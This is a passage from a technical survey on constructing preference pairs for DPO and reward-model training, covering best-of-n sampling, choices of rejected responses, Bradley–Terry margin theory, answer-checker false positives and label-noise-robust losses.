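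Pan and colleagues also kept the best chosen responses fixed and drew the rejected ones from the current policy during training. This reached 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. They cite Khaki and colleagues (2024), who found that best-versus-worst and best-versus-random pairs performed similarly on several tasks. That fits the 400-sample table, where training with an average rejected response worked almost as well as training with one at μ−2σ.

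The number of samples may hardly matter if the chosen response is already good. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with repeated rounds of DPO. They drew 1, 3, 5 or 7 responses per prompt and added one written by GPT-4o, a much stronger model, which also scored all the responses. The length-controlled win rate stayed between 43.9% and 46.0%, with no trend in the number of samples. Raising the minimum score gap from 1 to 5 on a 0-to-6 scale changed the win rate by at most 2.4 percentage points, while removing the GPT-4o responses lowered it by at least 6.

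Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration once, and the plain win rate on the 805 questions has a standard error of up to 1.9 points, so the small differences could be noise. GPT-4o also judged the final test and may have favoured models trained on its own responses.

How much better sampling helps may also depend on how good the policy already is. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* analyses a simplified case in which a response is a single number and its reward falls with the squared distance from a target. One response in each pair is the best of K samples, and the other is an ordinary draw. Compared with two ordinary draws, this multiplies the curvature of the loss, which indicates how precisely the data determines the policy, by

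$$\frac{\eta + 1}{2}$$

where η is the average squared distance of the best sample from the policy's mean, in units of the policy's variance. With very many samples, the best one lands almost exactly on the target. If the target is three standard deviations from the policy's mean, η approaches 9 and the curvature is five times as large. If the policy is already centred on the target, η approaches 0 and the curvature is halved. In this model, best-of-K pairs help most when the policy is far from good answers.

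The same work includes a small test on a language model. The researchers replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the policy's own highest-scoring samples and kept the original rejected responses. The resulting policy beat one trained on the original pairs in 52.7% of comparisons, and a further round of resampling raised this to 58.6%. The test did not vary how rejected responses were selected, so it supports using better chosen responses but is not evidence for or against using the worst of n as the rejected response.

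### Rejected responses with wrong answers

When an answer checker or unit tests can identify wrong solutions, the rejected response doesn't need a low score from a reward model, so developers can use wrong solutions that look right. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model to write such solutions, rewarding it most when the final answer was wrong but the solution kept to the required format and earned high marks for its reasoning. The researchers then ran DPO on three models that had already gone through reinforcement learning, using each model's own correct solutions as the chosen responses. The table gives average scores over seven benchmarks.

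| Model | After reinforcement learning | DPO with ordinary wrong samples | DPO with plausible wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

Ordinary wrong samples made every model worse on average, while plausible wrong ones improved every model by only 0.24 to 0.55 points over reinforcement learning alone. The abstract gives a 2.03% improvement, but that figure matches the difference from a model that the researchers had also fine-tuned on wrong solutions.

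One ablation shows that the checker is essential for choosing rejected solutions. DPO raised the mathematics average of the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 33.28 to 34.53 when the rejected solutions had to be plausible but wrong. When the researchers stopped requiring them to be wrong, DPO lowered the average to 26.99.

Plausible wrong solutions often score about as high on a reward model as correct ones, so the score gap between the two can be close to zero. In Xiao and colleagues' chat experiments, training on pairs with small gaps gave the worst results. But those experiments relied only on the reward model to decide which response was better, and a small gap made its ranking unreliable. A checker usually orders the pair correctly even when the two solutions look equally good.

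Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, asked which model should write the rejected solutions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on GPT-4o's solutions to coding problems. They then ran DPO, using further GPT-4o solutions that passed every unit test as the chosen responses and solutions that failed at least one test as the rejected responses. For each model size, they varied only the source of the rejected solutions.

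Using smaller models' failures as the rejected solutions worked better than using the trained model's own failures in all 18 combinations on the coding test. For the 14-billion-parameter model, replacing its original version's failures with a 3-billion-parameter model's added 3.1 points on coding and 1.9 on mathematics. In a mixing experiment, accuracy rose from 59.73% to 63.28% as the share of rejected solutions from a 1-billion-parameter model grew from zero to 100%. Writing the rejected solutions with smaller models took between 0.9% and 50.1% of the computing that the full-size model would have used.

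In control experiments with the three larger models, replacing the rejected solutions with gibberish of the same length gave about the same accuracy as supervised training on the chosen solutions alone. This is in line with Pan and colleagues' finding that the chosen responses account for most of the gain. Using real code from the wrong problem as the rejected solution beat gibberish at every model size, by as much as 1.28 points, and even code with its tokens shuffled did slightly better than gibberish. Part of the benefit therefore comes from rejected text that resembles the task, even when it contains no specific mistake for the policy to learn from.

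Cai and colleagues also found that less likely failures made better rejected responses. For each problem, they drew eight candidates from the same source model and chose one to which the reference model assigned either a high or a low probability. They kept only problems where the selected candidates passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. With a 1.5-billion-parameter source model, training on unlikely failures gave 63.14% accuracy, compared with 61.88% for likely ones. They suspect that likely failures are often near misses, which share so much with the correct solution that DPO has little to contrast. Razin and colleagues' work on likelihood displacement also points to problems with pairs whose responses are too similar.

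This preference for unlikely failures need not conflict with the benefit from plausible wrong solutions, because the two experiments measure different things. A solution can score highly under a reward model and still be unlikely under the policy, especially if another model wrote it, as happened with the plausible solutions. Cai and colleagues' models also learned from a stronger model's correct answers, while the models trained on plausible mistakes learned from their own correct answers.

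Xiao and colleagues' worst-of-200 responses worked poorly as rejected responses, although they may also have been unlikely under the policy. Cai and colleagues compared failures that were equally bad by the unit tests, whereas picking the lowest-scoring response from a larger sample makes the rejected response steadily worse. In both the chat and the coding experiments, the useful rejected responses were recognisable attempts at the task, and making them as bad as possible did not help.

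### Choosing n for each prompt

The experiments above use the same n for every prompt, whereas *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) decides after each sample whether to draw another. It treats a prompt's scores as draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, and first estimates both from three samples. It stops when the expected improvement in the best score is no greater than a fixed penalty per sample, which the developer sets. Sampling therefore ends early when the scores are all similar or when one response scores far above the rest. If a score falls below the lowest 1% of the predicted range, BEACON replaces it with the current mean when updating its estimates, so that one very bad response does not raise the expected improvement from further sampling. With a limit of 32 samples, it drew an average of 6.5 on mathematics problems for Qwen2.5-7B and reached 54.0%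 accuracy, compared with 55.2% when the researchers always drew 32. They also used it to build pairs for seven rounds of DPO on the same model. Accuracy on MATH500 was similar to that with a fixed n of 16, and the average number of samples fell as training progressed. Stopping early also makes extreme low scores rarer, which could improve the rejected responses, but this experiment does not separate that effect from the savings in computing.

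## What a reward model learns from best-of-n pairs

Developers can also use best-of-n pairs to train a reward model, which then selects the next dataset or supplies the reward in online reinforcement learning. How accurately the model ranks new responses depends on n and on how the developer picks the rejected response.

The Bradley–Terry model behind these scores dates from 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Each item has a positive strength s, and item a beats item b with probability

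$$\frac{s_a}{s_a + s_b}$$

An item three times as strong as its opponent wins 75% of the time. Writing each strength as s = e^r, as Lambert does, gives the score form σ(r_a − r_b). Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over pairs of a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l.

The pairwise loss does not determine the average score for each prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) split 356 prompts into halves by length and scored the responses with 17 released reward models. All 17 gave lower average scores on the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, although human helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the halves.

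### West-of-N

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, trained reward models on best-versus-worst pairs. The name combines "worst" and "best-of-n". Their method has three steps:

1. Train a base preference model on half of a set of human comparisons. It reads two responses together and predicts which one a person would prefer.
2. For each prompt in the other half, sample 64 responses from the policy and run a knockout tournament to find the approximate best and worst.
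3. Train a new reward model, which scores one response at a time, on equal parts of human comparisons and best-versus-worst pairs.

The results below are for summaries of Reddit posts. The last column shows how often the reward model's top pick from 64 responses beat a single response from the same policy, as judged by a separate preference model.

| Training data | Agreement with held-out human comparisons | Win rate of the best of 64 |
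|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus pairs of two samples | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best-versus-random pairs | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best-versus-worst pairs | 72.5% | 90.4% |

With only two samples, the base model has to label every pair, including near-ties, and its mistakes become training data. The best and worst of 64 samples usually differ enough that the model rarely gets their order wrong. Pace and colleagues proved that as n grows without limit, the label is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε, or 80% for ε = 0.1. The proof assumes that the model's predicted preference probabilities are always within ε of the true ones, and that there is some pair of responses in which one is certain to be preferred. GPT-4, used as an independent check, agreed with the labels more often as n rose towards 64.

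In *West-of-N*, then, a larger n helped by reducing labelling errors. Pukdee and colleagues analysed what n does when the ranking has no errors.

### The scores that fit independent pairs

They began with a simplified construction, in which the chosen response is the best of n and the rejected one is a fresh draw from the policy. The fresh draw can be better than the chosen response. Let π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) be the probability that best-of-n selects y. A pair with y chosen and y′ rejected then has probability π⁽ⁿ⁾(y)π(y′). Among all pairs that contain these two responses, y is the chosen one in a share

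$$\frac{\pi^{(n)}(y)\,\pi(y')}{\pi^{(n)}(y)\,\pi(y') + \pi^{(n)}(y')\,\pi(y)}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by π(y)π(y′) turns this into the Bradley–Terry formula, with π⁽ⁿ⁾(y)/π(y) as the strength of y. With unlimited data, the best-fitting score is therefore

$$r_n(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where c(x) is any constant for the prompt. A response scores highly if best-of-n selects it much more often than the policy writes it.

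To see that the ranking survives, take the best-of-n formula Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ and factor out F − F⁻, which equals π(y). What remains is the strength:

$$\frac{\pi^{(n)}(y)}{\pi(y)} = F^{n-1} + F^{n-2}F^- + \dots + (F^-)^{n-1}$$

Both quantiles rise with the true reward, so the sum does too, and a better response always gets a higher score.

The distances between scores do change. Suppose a policy produces responses A, B, C and D with equal probability, and their true rewards are 9, 8, 3 and 2. The table sets c(x) to zero. In its last column, the rejected response is the worst of a separate, independent draw of four, so the worst-of-4 probability replaces π(y) in the score.

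| Response | True reward | Chance of being best of 4 | Learned score, n = 4 | Learned score, n = 16 | Learned score against worst of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 68.4% | 1.01 | 1.38 | 5.16 |
| B | 8 | 25.4% | 0.02 | −3.22 | 1.47 |
| C | 3 | 5.9% | −1.45 | −9.70 | −1.47 |
| D | 2 | 0.4% | −4.16 | −20.79 | −5.16 |

The true rewards differ most between B and C, by 5 points. When the rejected response is a fresh draw, the learned scores differ most between C and D, whose true rewards differ by only 1. Changing the true rewards to 9, 4, 3.9 and 0 would leave every learned score the same, because best-of-n selection uses only the order of the responses.

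*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. That is enough for picking the best or worst of n samples, but a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the scores as rewards is also affected by how far apart the scores are.

### Why pairs from one pool don't fit exactly

In practice, both responses in a pair come from the same n samples, so if the ranking has no errors, A beats B in every pair that contains both. If the rejected response is instead drawn independently and n = 4, A wins only 73% of those pairs, because B is sometimes the best of four when the independent draw is A. How often B wins determines how far apart the fitted scores of A and B should be.

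If a lower-ranked response never beats a higher-ranked one, the Bradley–Terry fit has no finite solution unless something limits the scores. The formula gives a 100% win rate only when the score gap is infinite, so once every pair is in the right order, doubling all the scores always lowers the loss. When the scores are limited, the gaps between them depend on that limit.

As n grows, upsets become rare in the independent construction too. A fresh rollout outscores the best of 4 at most 20% of the time, and the best of 16 at most 5.9%. The two kinds of dataset become more alike, and so do the best-fitting reward models from the same bounded family. Pukdee and colleagues compared these models by their margins, the score gaps between pairs of responses. They proved that the average squared difference in margins is at most a constant divided by n − 1 for best-versus-random pairs, and a constant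 times ρⁿ for best-versus-worst pairs, with ρ below 1.

The exponential rate is a weaker guarantee for long texts, because ρ in the proof is close to 1 whenever the policy rarely writes the single best or worst possible response. In the four-response example, ρ is 0.75 and ρ¹⁶ is about 0.01. If the best possible response appears once in a million rollouts, ρ¹⁶ is above 0.9999. The theorem then guarantees almost nothing at the values of n that developers use, though the actual difference may be much smaller than the bound.

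The independence requirement comes from earlier work by the same researchers. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed that drawing the chosen and rejected responses independently for each prompt guarantees an exact Bradley–Terry fit. When no exact fit exists, training finds the closest approximation. In a synthetic test with 131,072 pairs, the predicted win probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the preferences did not follow the model and 2.8 when they did. The researchers warn that editing a bad response into a good one can badly violate the independence assumption, because the two texts then depend on each other.

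### Wider margins, fewer kinds of comparison

For independent pairs, the margin between two responses grows in proportion to n, apart from a term that stays bounded:

$$r_n(x,y) - r_n(x,y') = n \log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')} + \text{bounded term}$$

For large n, each extra sample adds about log(1/0.75), or 0.29, to the margin between A and B. The margin is 0.99 at n = 4 and 4.59 at n = 16. A reward model trained on limited data estimates every margin with some error. It reverses the order of two responses only if the error exceeds the true margin, so wider margins make the ranking easier to learn.

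However, a larger n concentrates the dataset on fewer kinds of comparison. The table shows how often two of the six possible comparisons occur in the example, after identical pairs are removed.

| Rejected response | Comparison | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draw | A with D | 16.7% | 22.9% | 33.0% |
| Independent draw | B with C | 16.7% | 10.4% | 0.3% |
| Worst of the same pool | A with D | 16.7% | 43.7% | 98.0% |
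| Worst of the same pool | B with C | 16.7% | 5.6% | 0.002% |

When the rejected response is an independent draw and n = 16, almost every pair compares A with one of the other three, so the data contain little direct evidence on whether C is better than D. Their win rates against A provide little indirect evidence either. C wins about one in 65,000 of these comparisons and D about one in 4 billion, so in a realistic dataset both lose every time. If the rejected response is instead the worst of the same pool, B and C nearly disappear from the data. A network can fill some of these gaps by generalising from other prompts.

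Pukdee and colleagues measure coverage with a quantity called connectivity:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta_f - \Delta_g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta_f - \Delta_g)^2\big]}$$

Here f and g are any two reward models in the family, and Δ_f and Δ_g are the margins they assign to a pair. If λ is near zero, two reward models can agree on nearly all training comparisons and still disagree on test comparisons, so the training data can't determine which is right. The proved lower bound on connectivity shrinks exponentially with n, but the upper bound does not go to zero, so it is possible but unproved that connectivity falls toward zero as n grows. In both the synthetic and the UltraFeedback experiments, measured connectivity fell as n rose.

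In their earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues tested whether margin and connectivity matter on ordinary preference data. They trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset, and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts.

| Training dataset | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
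| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but beat HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focus on safety and cover fewer of the comparisons in the test. UltraFeedback did best, with the largest margins and moderate connectivity, but it also had the advantage of matching the test prompts. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of margin size, connectivity and similarity to the test.

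### Scarce and plentiful labels

The balance between margins and coverage depends on how many labelled pairs the developer can afford. In the accuracy bound that Pukdee and colleagues derive, the penalty for estimation error is proportional to

$$\frac{C_m}{n^2 \lambda}$$

where m is the number of pairs and C_m shrinks as m grows. With few pairs, estimation error is large, and they recommend a large n so that wide margins protect the ranking. With plentiful pairs, the error is already small, and they recommend a small n, with the saved computing spent on more pairs.

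The bound supports only part of this advice. It implies that the choice of n matters less when there are many pairs, but it doesn't imply that the best n gets smaller, because C_m scales the penalty by the same factor at every n. The evidence for switching to a smaller n comes from experiments.

In the synthetic experiment, the prompts and responses were 16 random vectors, and a small neural network defined the true reward. The researchers drew the rejected responses independently and tested the learned reward on all pairs equally. With few training pairs, larger n gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 pairs upwards, n = 2 matched or beat the larger values, and with 131,072 pairs it beat n = 8 by up to 10 points.

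A more realistic test used responses to UltraFeedback prompts sampled from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model, as the true ranking. A linear layer was trained on top of a frozen copy of the Llama model. Larger n again helped when there were few pairs. Best-versus-worst pairs also beat best-versus-random pairs in small datasets, but the two performed about equally in large ones.

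This time, n = 2 caught up with the larger values when there were enough pairs, but did not overtake them. The researchers suggest that connectivity mattered less here because the test did not cover all kinds of comparison equally. Responses from three other models showed the same broad pattern, with more variation when there were few pairs.

Training the reward model on 2,048 pairs at n = 16 gave the same accuracy as training it on 8,192 pairs at n = 2.

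| | n = 16 | n = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Responses generated (pairs × n) | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Pairwise comparisons to find every winner | 30,720 | 8,192 |

As the researchers state, the smaller n needs half as many generated responses. The last row complicates their advice for scarce labels. They estimate that finding the best of n takes about log₂ n comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Finding the winner takes n − 1 comparisons, or 15 for n = 16. If annotators compare two responses at a time, the larger n therefore needs almost four times as much labelling for the same accuracy. It saves labelling effort only if an annotator can pick the best of 16 in less time than four separate comparisons take. That is plausible for images, which people can view side by side, but less so for long answers.

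### Reshaping the pool of responses

Increasing n widens every margin. A developer can also widen the margins that matter most for a particular use by changing the pool from which the n responses come. The margin formula depends on F(y)/F(y′), so the margin between two responses grows faster with n when more of the pool ranks between them. In the four-response example, the A–C margin grows by about 0.69 per extra sample. If the policy instead produced B 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, that margin would grow by about 1.61 per extra sample.

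Pukdee and colleagues tested this by making a band of scores more or less common. Each band covered 30% of the responses to a prompt, and their sampling rule raised that share to about 68% or lowered it to about 8%. They trained reward models on 512 best-versus-random pairs with n = 4, and averaged the results over 10 runs.

| Type of data | Changes that raised accuracy | Changes that lowered accuracy |
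|---|---|---|
| Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) | More low-scoring responses | More high-scoring responses; fewer low-scoring ones |
| Reasoning (GSM8K) | Fewer medium-scoring responses | More high-scoring responses |
| General (UltraFeedback) | Fewer medium- to high-scoring responses | More medium- to high-scoring responses |

The safety test measures whether the reward model can tell harmful responses from acceptable ones. The researchers had predicted that flawed but not dangerous responses would help because they rank between harmful and acceptable ones, and they interpret the benefit of low-scoring responses the same way.

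The reasoning result needs more explanation, because the advice had been to fill the pool with nearly correct solutions. The Llama model was already good at these problems, and its responses clustered around a reward score of 25. Correct solutions in the test scored about the same, while incorrect ones averaged about 15. Adding high-scoring responses therefore left even less of the pool between the two groups. For general data, the test compares responses across a wide range of quality, and spreading the pool over that range worked better than concentrating it.

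All three patterns are consistent with the theory, but the researchers tried five bands in both directions on each dataset and explained some of the results afterwards. The reasoning test also favoured the Skywork model's own ranking, because the researchers kept only pairs in which Skywork scored the correct solution at least 2 points higher than the wrong one. They filtered the pairs this way because Skywork often scored wrong solutions above correct ones.

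### Ranking errors and policy training

The theory assumes that the ranker always orders the n responses correctly. The UltraFeedback experiment could not test this assumption because it used Skywork scores both to create the training pairs and to define the correct answers. If a ranker consistently prefers longer answers, the same derivation applies to its ranking instead of the true one. The reward model then learns the preference for length, and a larger n widens the margins in favour of longer answers. *West-of-N* found that random mistakes are less of a problem at large n.

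The analysis also stops at the reward model's accuracy and does not train a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that accuracy alone doesn't determine how fast a policy improves. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the starting policy's responses, reinforcement learning raises the true reward slowly, even if the ranking is perfect. The same reward model can therefore suit one policy and not another. Wider margins from a larger n might help by spreading the scores, but GRPO would cancel a uniform widening when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

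## Wrong solutions that pass a mathematics answer checker

An answer checker ignores the working, so a solution with faulty reasoning can pass, as rollout 6 did in the pen example, and enter the dataset as correct. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that such solutions become more common as developers draw more samples per problem. They tested this with repeated rounds of DPO and proposed correcting a model's failed solutions instead of sampling until one passes.

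### Why hard problems have more false positives

Suppose the policy solves a problem correctly with probability α, and the checker accepts an incorrect solution with probability ε and never rejects a correct one. A share α of all rollouts pass because they are correct, and a share (1−α)ε pass in error. Among the accepted solutions, the share of false positives is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}$$

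If ε = 0.05 and α = 0.5, the checker accepts on average 500 correct solutions and 25 incorrect ones out of 1,000 rollouts, so about 5% of the accepted solutions are wrong. If α is 0.05 instead, it accepts 50 correct solutions and about 48 incorrect ones, so about 49% are wrong. The checker has the same error rates on both problems, but rollouts on the harder one include more incorrect solutions and fewer correct ones.

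| True success rate α | Wrong solutions among those accepted | Chance of a pass and a fail, n = 2 | Chance of a pass and a fail, n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6% | 17.2% | 79.8% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 49.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 48.7% | 17.6% | 80.6% |
| 0.01 | 83.2% | 11.2% | 62.5% |
| 0 | 100% | 9.5% | 56.0% |

The formula does not depend on the sampling width n, so for a given problem, a randomly chosen passing solution is equally likely to be wrong whether it came from 2 samples or 200. Wide sampling still raises the share of wrong solutions in the dataset because it admits more problems that the model rarely solves, and passing solutions to those problems are more often wrong. If half of the problems have α = 0.5, half have α = 0.05, and each supplies at most one pair, 16% of the chosen solutions are wrong at n = 2 and 24% at n = 16. Wide sampling also admits problems that the model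 can never solve, and every solution accepted for them is wrong.

Rao and colleagues focus on the problems that each increase in n adds to the dataset. If a problem first yields a passing solution on attempt N, its observed pass rate is 1/N, which gives an estimate of α, the chance that a sampled solution is correct. If the checker passes 5% of wrong solutions (ε = 0.05), the implied share of passing solutions that are wrong is 5% at N = 2, 37% at N = 8 and 79% at N = 16. From N = 20 onwards, checker errors alone could explain the pass.

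### What human evaluators found

To test the prediction, Rao and colleagues sampled up to eight solutions per problem from Qwen3-8B. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a passing and a failing solution. Three evaluators with PhDs in mathematics read 100 passing solutions from each group, without knowing which group a solution came from. Two language models judged 1,000 from each group.

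| Evaluator | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The table shows the share of passing solutions that each evaluator considered wrong. With 100 solutions per group, chance could explain the rise from 28% to 35%, but is unlikely to explain the rise to 49%. Only one person read each solution, so the data don't show how often the evaluators would have agreed. The first group also leaves out the easiest problems, because a pair needs a failing solution as well as a passing one.

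Both models also found more errors in the later groups, but far fewer than the human evaluators did. For problems that took five to eight attempts, DeepSeek found errors at half the human rate and Qwen at about a quarter of it. If the human evaluators were right, a developer who filtered the dataset with either model would leave many flawed solutions in it.

The human rates are much higher than other audits of answer checkers suggest. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at least 99% of the answers accepted by rule-based mathematics checkers are correct. The checkers' more common mistake is to reject correct answers, 7 to 14% of them on average, often because of formatting or notation.

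The two findings probably differ because they are based on different definitions of a correct solution. In audits, a solution usually counts as correct if its final answer is right. Rao and colleagues told the model judges to also fail right answers that lack a reliable derivation, and their examples of lucky guesses contain steps that make no sense. In their setting, ε is therefore mostly the chance that bad reasoning ends at the right answer.

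### How far a rare solution moves the policy

Rao and colleagues have a second objection to wide sampling, which applies even to a perfect checker. To raise the probability of a correct solution from α to η, training must move the policy by a KL divergence of at least

$$\eta \log\frac{\eta}{\alpha} + (1-\eta)\log\frac{1-\eta}{1-\alpha}$$

Raising a policy's success rate from α = 0.5 to η = 0.8 requires a KL divergence of at least 0.19 nats from the original policy. Starting from α = 1/16, it requires at least 1.73 nats. For η = 1, the bound becomes log(1/α), which is the divergence of a policy restricted to its correct responses. If a problem's first correct solution comes on attempt N, the estimated bound grows roughly as η log N. Rao and colleagues conclude that training on solutions found only after many attempts risks large, unstable updates.

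The bound applies to any method that teaches the policy to solve the problem, however it obtains the solution. This includes their own method, which creates examples for problems the model has just failed twice.

They also measured the divergence on the MATH500 benchmark after training. It was 0.0031 with 2 samples per problem, 0.0071 with 16, and 0.0029 with their method. However, the 16-sample run had three times as many training pairs as the 2-sample run, and more updates alone could have moved the policy further.

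### Accuracy with 2 to 16 samples

In each of four training rounds, the current model attempted 40,000 problems. The baseline method, DPO-R1, paired one passing and one failing solution to each problem, both chosen at random. Rao and colleagues compared it with their method, PACE, which draws two samples and corrects a failed solution if neither passes. The table gives average accuracy (%) on five mathematics benchmarks, with the standard deviation over three random seeds and the number of training pairs in brackets.

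| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| DPO-R1, n = 2 | 21.7 ± 0.5 (5,246) | 56.7 ± 0.2 (3,479) | 56.7 ± 0.4 (3,403) |
| DPO-R1, n = 4 | 21.1 ± 0.8 (9,692) | 57.5 ± 0.4 (5,127) | 56.5 ± 0.2 (6,073) |
| DPO-R1, n = 8 | 20.6 ± 0.5 (13,224) | 57.3 ± 0.4 (8,403) | 56.9 ± 0.0 (10,211) |
| DPO-R1, n = 16 | 20.7 ± 0.3 (16,241) | 57.8 ± 0.3 (8,964) | 56.9 ± 0.2 (10,543) |
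| PACE | 22.2 ± 0.5 (6,197) | 57.5 ± 0.3 (10,717) | 57.6 ± 0.7 (9,028) |

Increasing the number of samples from 2 to 16 hurt accuracy on only one of four models. On Llama, it tripled the number of pairs and lowered accuracy by one point. It raised accuracy by 1.1 points on Qwen3-4B and made almost no difference on Qwen3-8B. In a smaller test, with Qwen3-0.6B answering without extended reasoning, accuracy rose steadily from 33.7% at n = 2 to 36.3% at n = 16, while PACE reached 34.1%.

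PACE's half-point lead over two-sample DPO-R1 on Llama is no larger than the standard deviations. Its advantage over using 16 samples is mainly speed; on Qwen3-4B, it was about as accurate and took a fifth of the processing time per problem.

A test with equal amounts of data weakens the case that false positives caused the decline on Llama. Rao and colleagues trained Llama on 5,000 pairs from each setting of n. Accuracy was 21.3% for n = 2 and n = 4, and 21.4% for n = 8 and n = 16. They describe a drop at n = 16, but the figures they report show none. If the extra false positives lowered accuracy substantially, they should have done so here too, unless the harder problems brought an equal benefit. The decline may instead come from training on more pairs over several rounds. After the first round, the 16-sample model was at 21.5%, ahead of PACE at 19.8%, and it got worse only later.

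### How PACE corrects a failed solution

PACE builds its pairs in these steps:

1. The model writes two solutions. If one passes and the other fails, they form an ordinary pair. If both pass, the problem supplies no pair.
2. If both fail, the model receives the problem, a failed solution and the correct final answer. It then writes a new solution that leads to that answer.
3. A filter removes the final answer from the new solution. The model reads the remaining reasoning and has to reach the correct answer again.
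4. If it succeeds, the new solution becomes the chosen response. The rejected response is the failed solution to which the model gives the higher probability.

STaR's hints also gave the model the correct answer, but not its failed attempt. DPO-R1 uses the reference answer only to check finished solutions. PACE puts the answer in the prompt, which lets the model write solutions that it might not find in hundreds of ordinary samples. The two methods therefore differ in more than the number of samples. PACE needs a stored answer to show the model, so it wouldn't work with a judge that only gives scores.

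Knowing the answer also makes it easier to write a solution that only appears to justify it. The filter catches some of these, but a solution can end with the answer and still contain an earlier error. One of the corrected solutions that Rao and colleagues print has minor logical errors. Their human evaluation covered sampled solutions but not corrected ones, so it doesn't show which kind is more reliable.

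The ablations on Llama suggest that corrections can also lower accuracy. Accuracy was 21.7% with two samples and no corrections. Adding corrections without the filter gave 21.0%, and showing the model the answer but not its failed attempt gave 18.0%. Only the full procedure, at 22.2%, did better than using no corrections. Supervised training on the corrected solutions alone gave 11.0%, well below the untrained model.

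### Replacing a fifth of the answers with zero

In another test, Rao and colleagues replaced the reference answers to 20% of the problems with "0". For those problems, the checker then accepted solutions whose final answer was 0 and rejected correct ones. The table shows Llama's accuracy after each round and the share of corrupted problems for which the method produced a pair favouring a "0" solution.

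| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Corrupted problems with a "0" pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-R1, n = 2 | 20.0% | 19.1% | 16.8% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| DPO-R1, n = 16 | 19.5% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% | 28.1% |
| PACE | 18.3% | 19.1% | 20.1% | 20.4% | 4.9% |

The last column is close to what we would expect from independent sampling. If two samples include a solution with the answer "0" for 4.3% of corrupted problems, about 2.2% of individual samples give that answer, and 16 samples should include one for about 30% of problems. The model doesn't need to learn anything about the corrupted answers to produce this result.

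Of the 40,000 problems in each round, 8,000 had a corrupted answer, so the 16-sample method produced about 2,250 bad pairs (15% of its dataset) and the two-sample method about 340 (9%). Despite having fewer bad pairs, the two-sample model did much worse and ended less accurate than before training. Rao and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of useful pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the test on clean answers, where the two-sample method improved Llama with only 5,246 pairs. They give no error bars for the corruption test, so the drop may be specific to one run.

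### Correcting DPO for flipped labels

If a developer knows roughly how often labels are wrong, another option is to change the loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each pair has the same probability δ of having its chosen and rejected responses swapped. With ℒ(w, l) for the DPO loss on the pair as labelled and ℒ(l, w) for the loss with the two responses exchanged, their corrected loss is

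$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\delta)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) - \delta\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\delta}$$

Averaged over the random swaps, the corrected loss equals the ordinary DPO loss on the correct labels. In the pen example, the pair had an ordinary loss of 0.598 after one update, and would have had a loss of 0.798 with the responses swapped. For δ = 0.1, the corrected loss is 0.573 if the label is right and 0.823 if it is swapped. Since 90% of labels are right, the average is 0.598, the same as the ordinary loss on the correct label.

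An older variant, conservative DPO, adds the two terms instead of subtracting one from the other. It is biased, but it keeps the policy from becoming too sure of any label. At δ = 0.1, its loss is lowest when the policy implies a 90% chance that the chosen response is better. The corrected loss has no minimum for a pair that appears only once, because widening the margin always lowers it.

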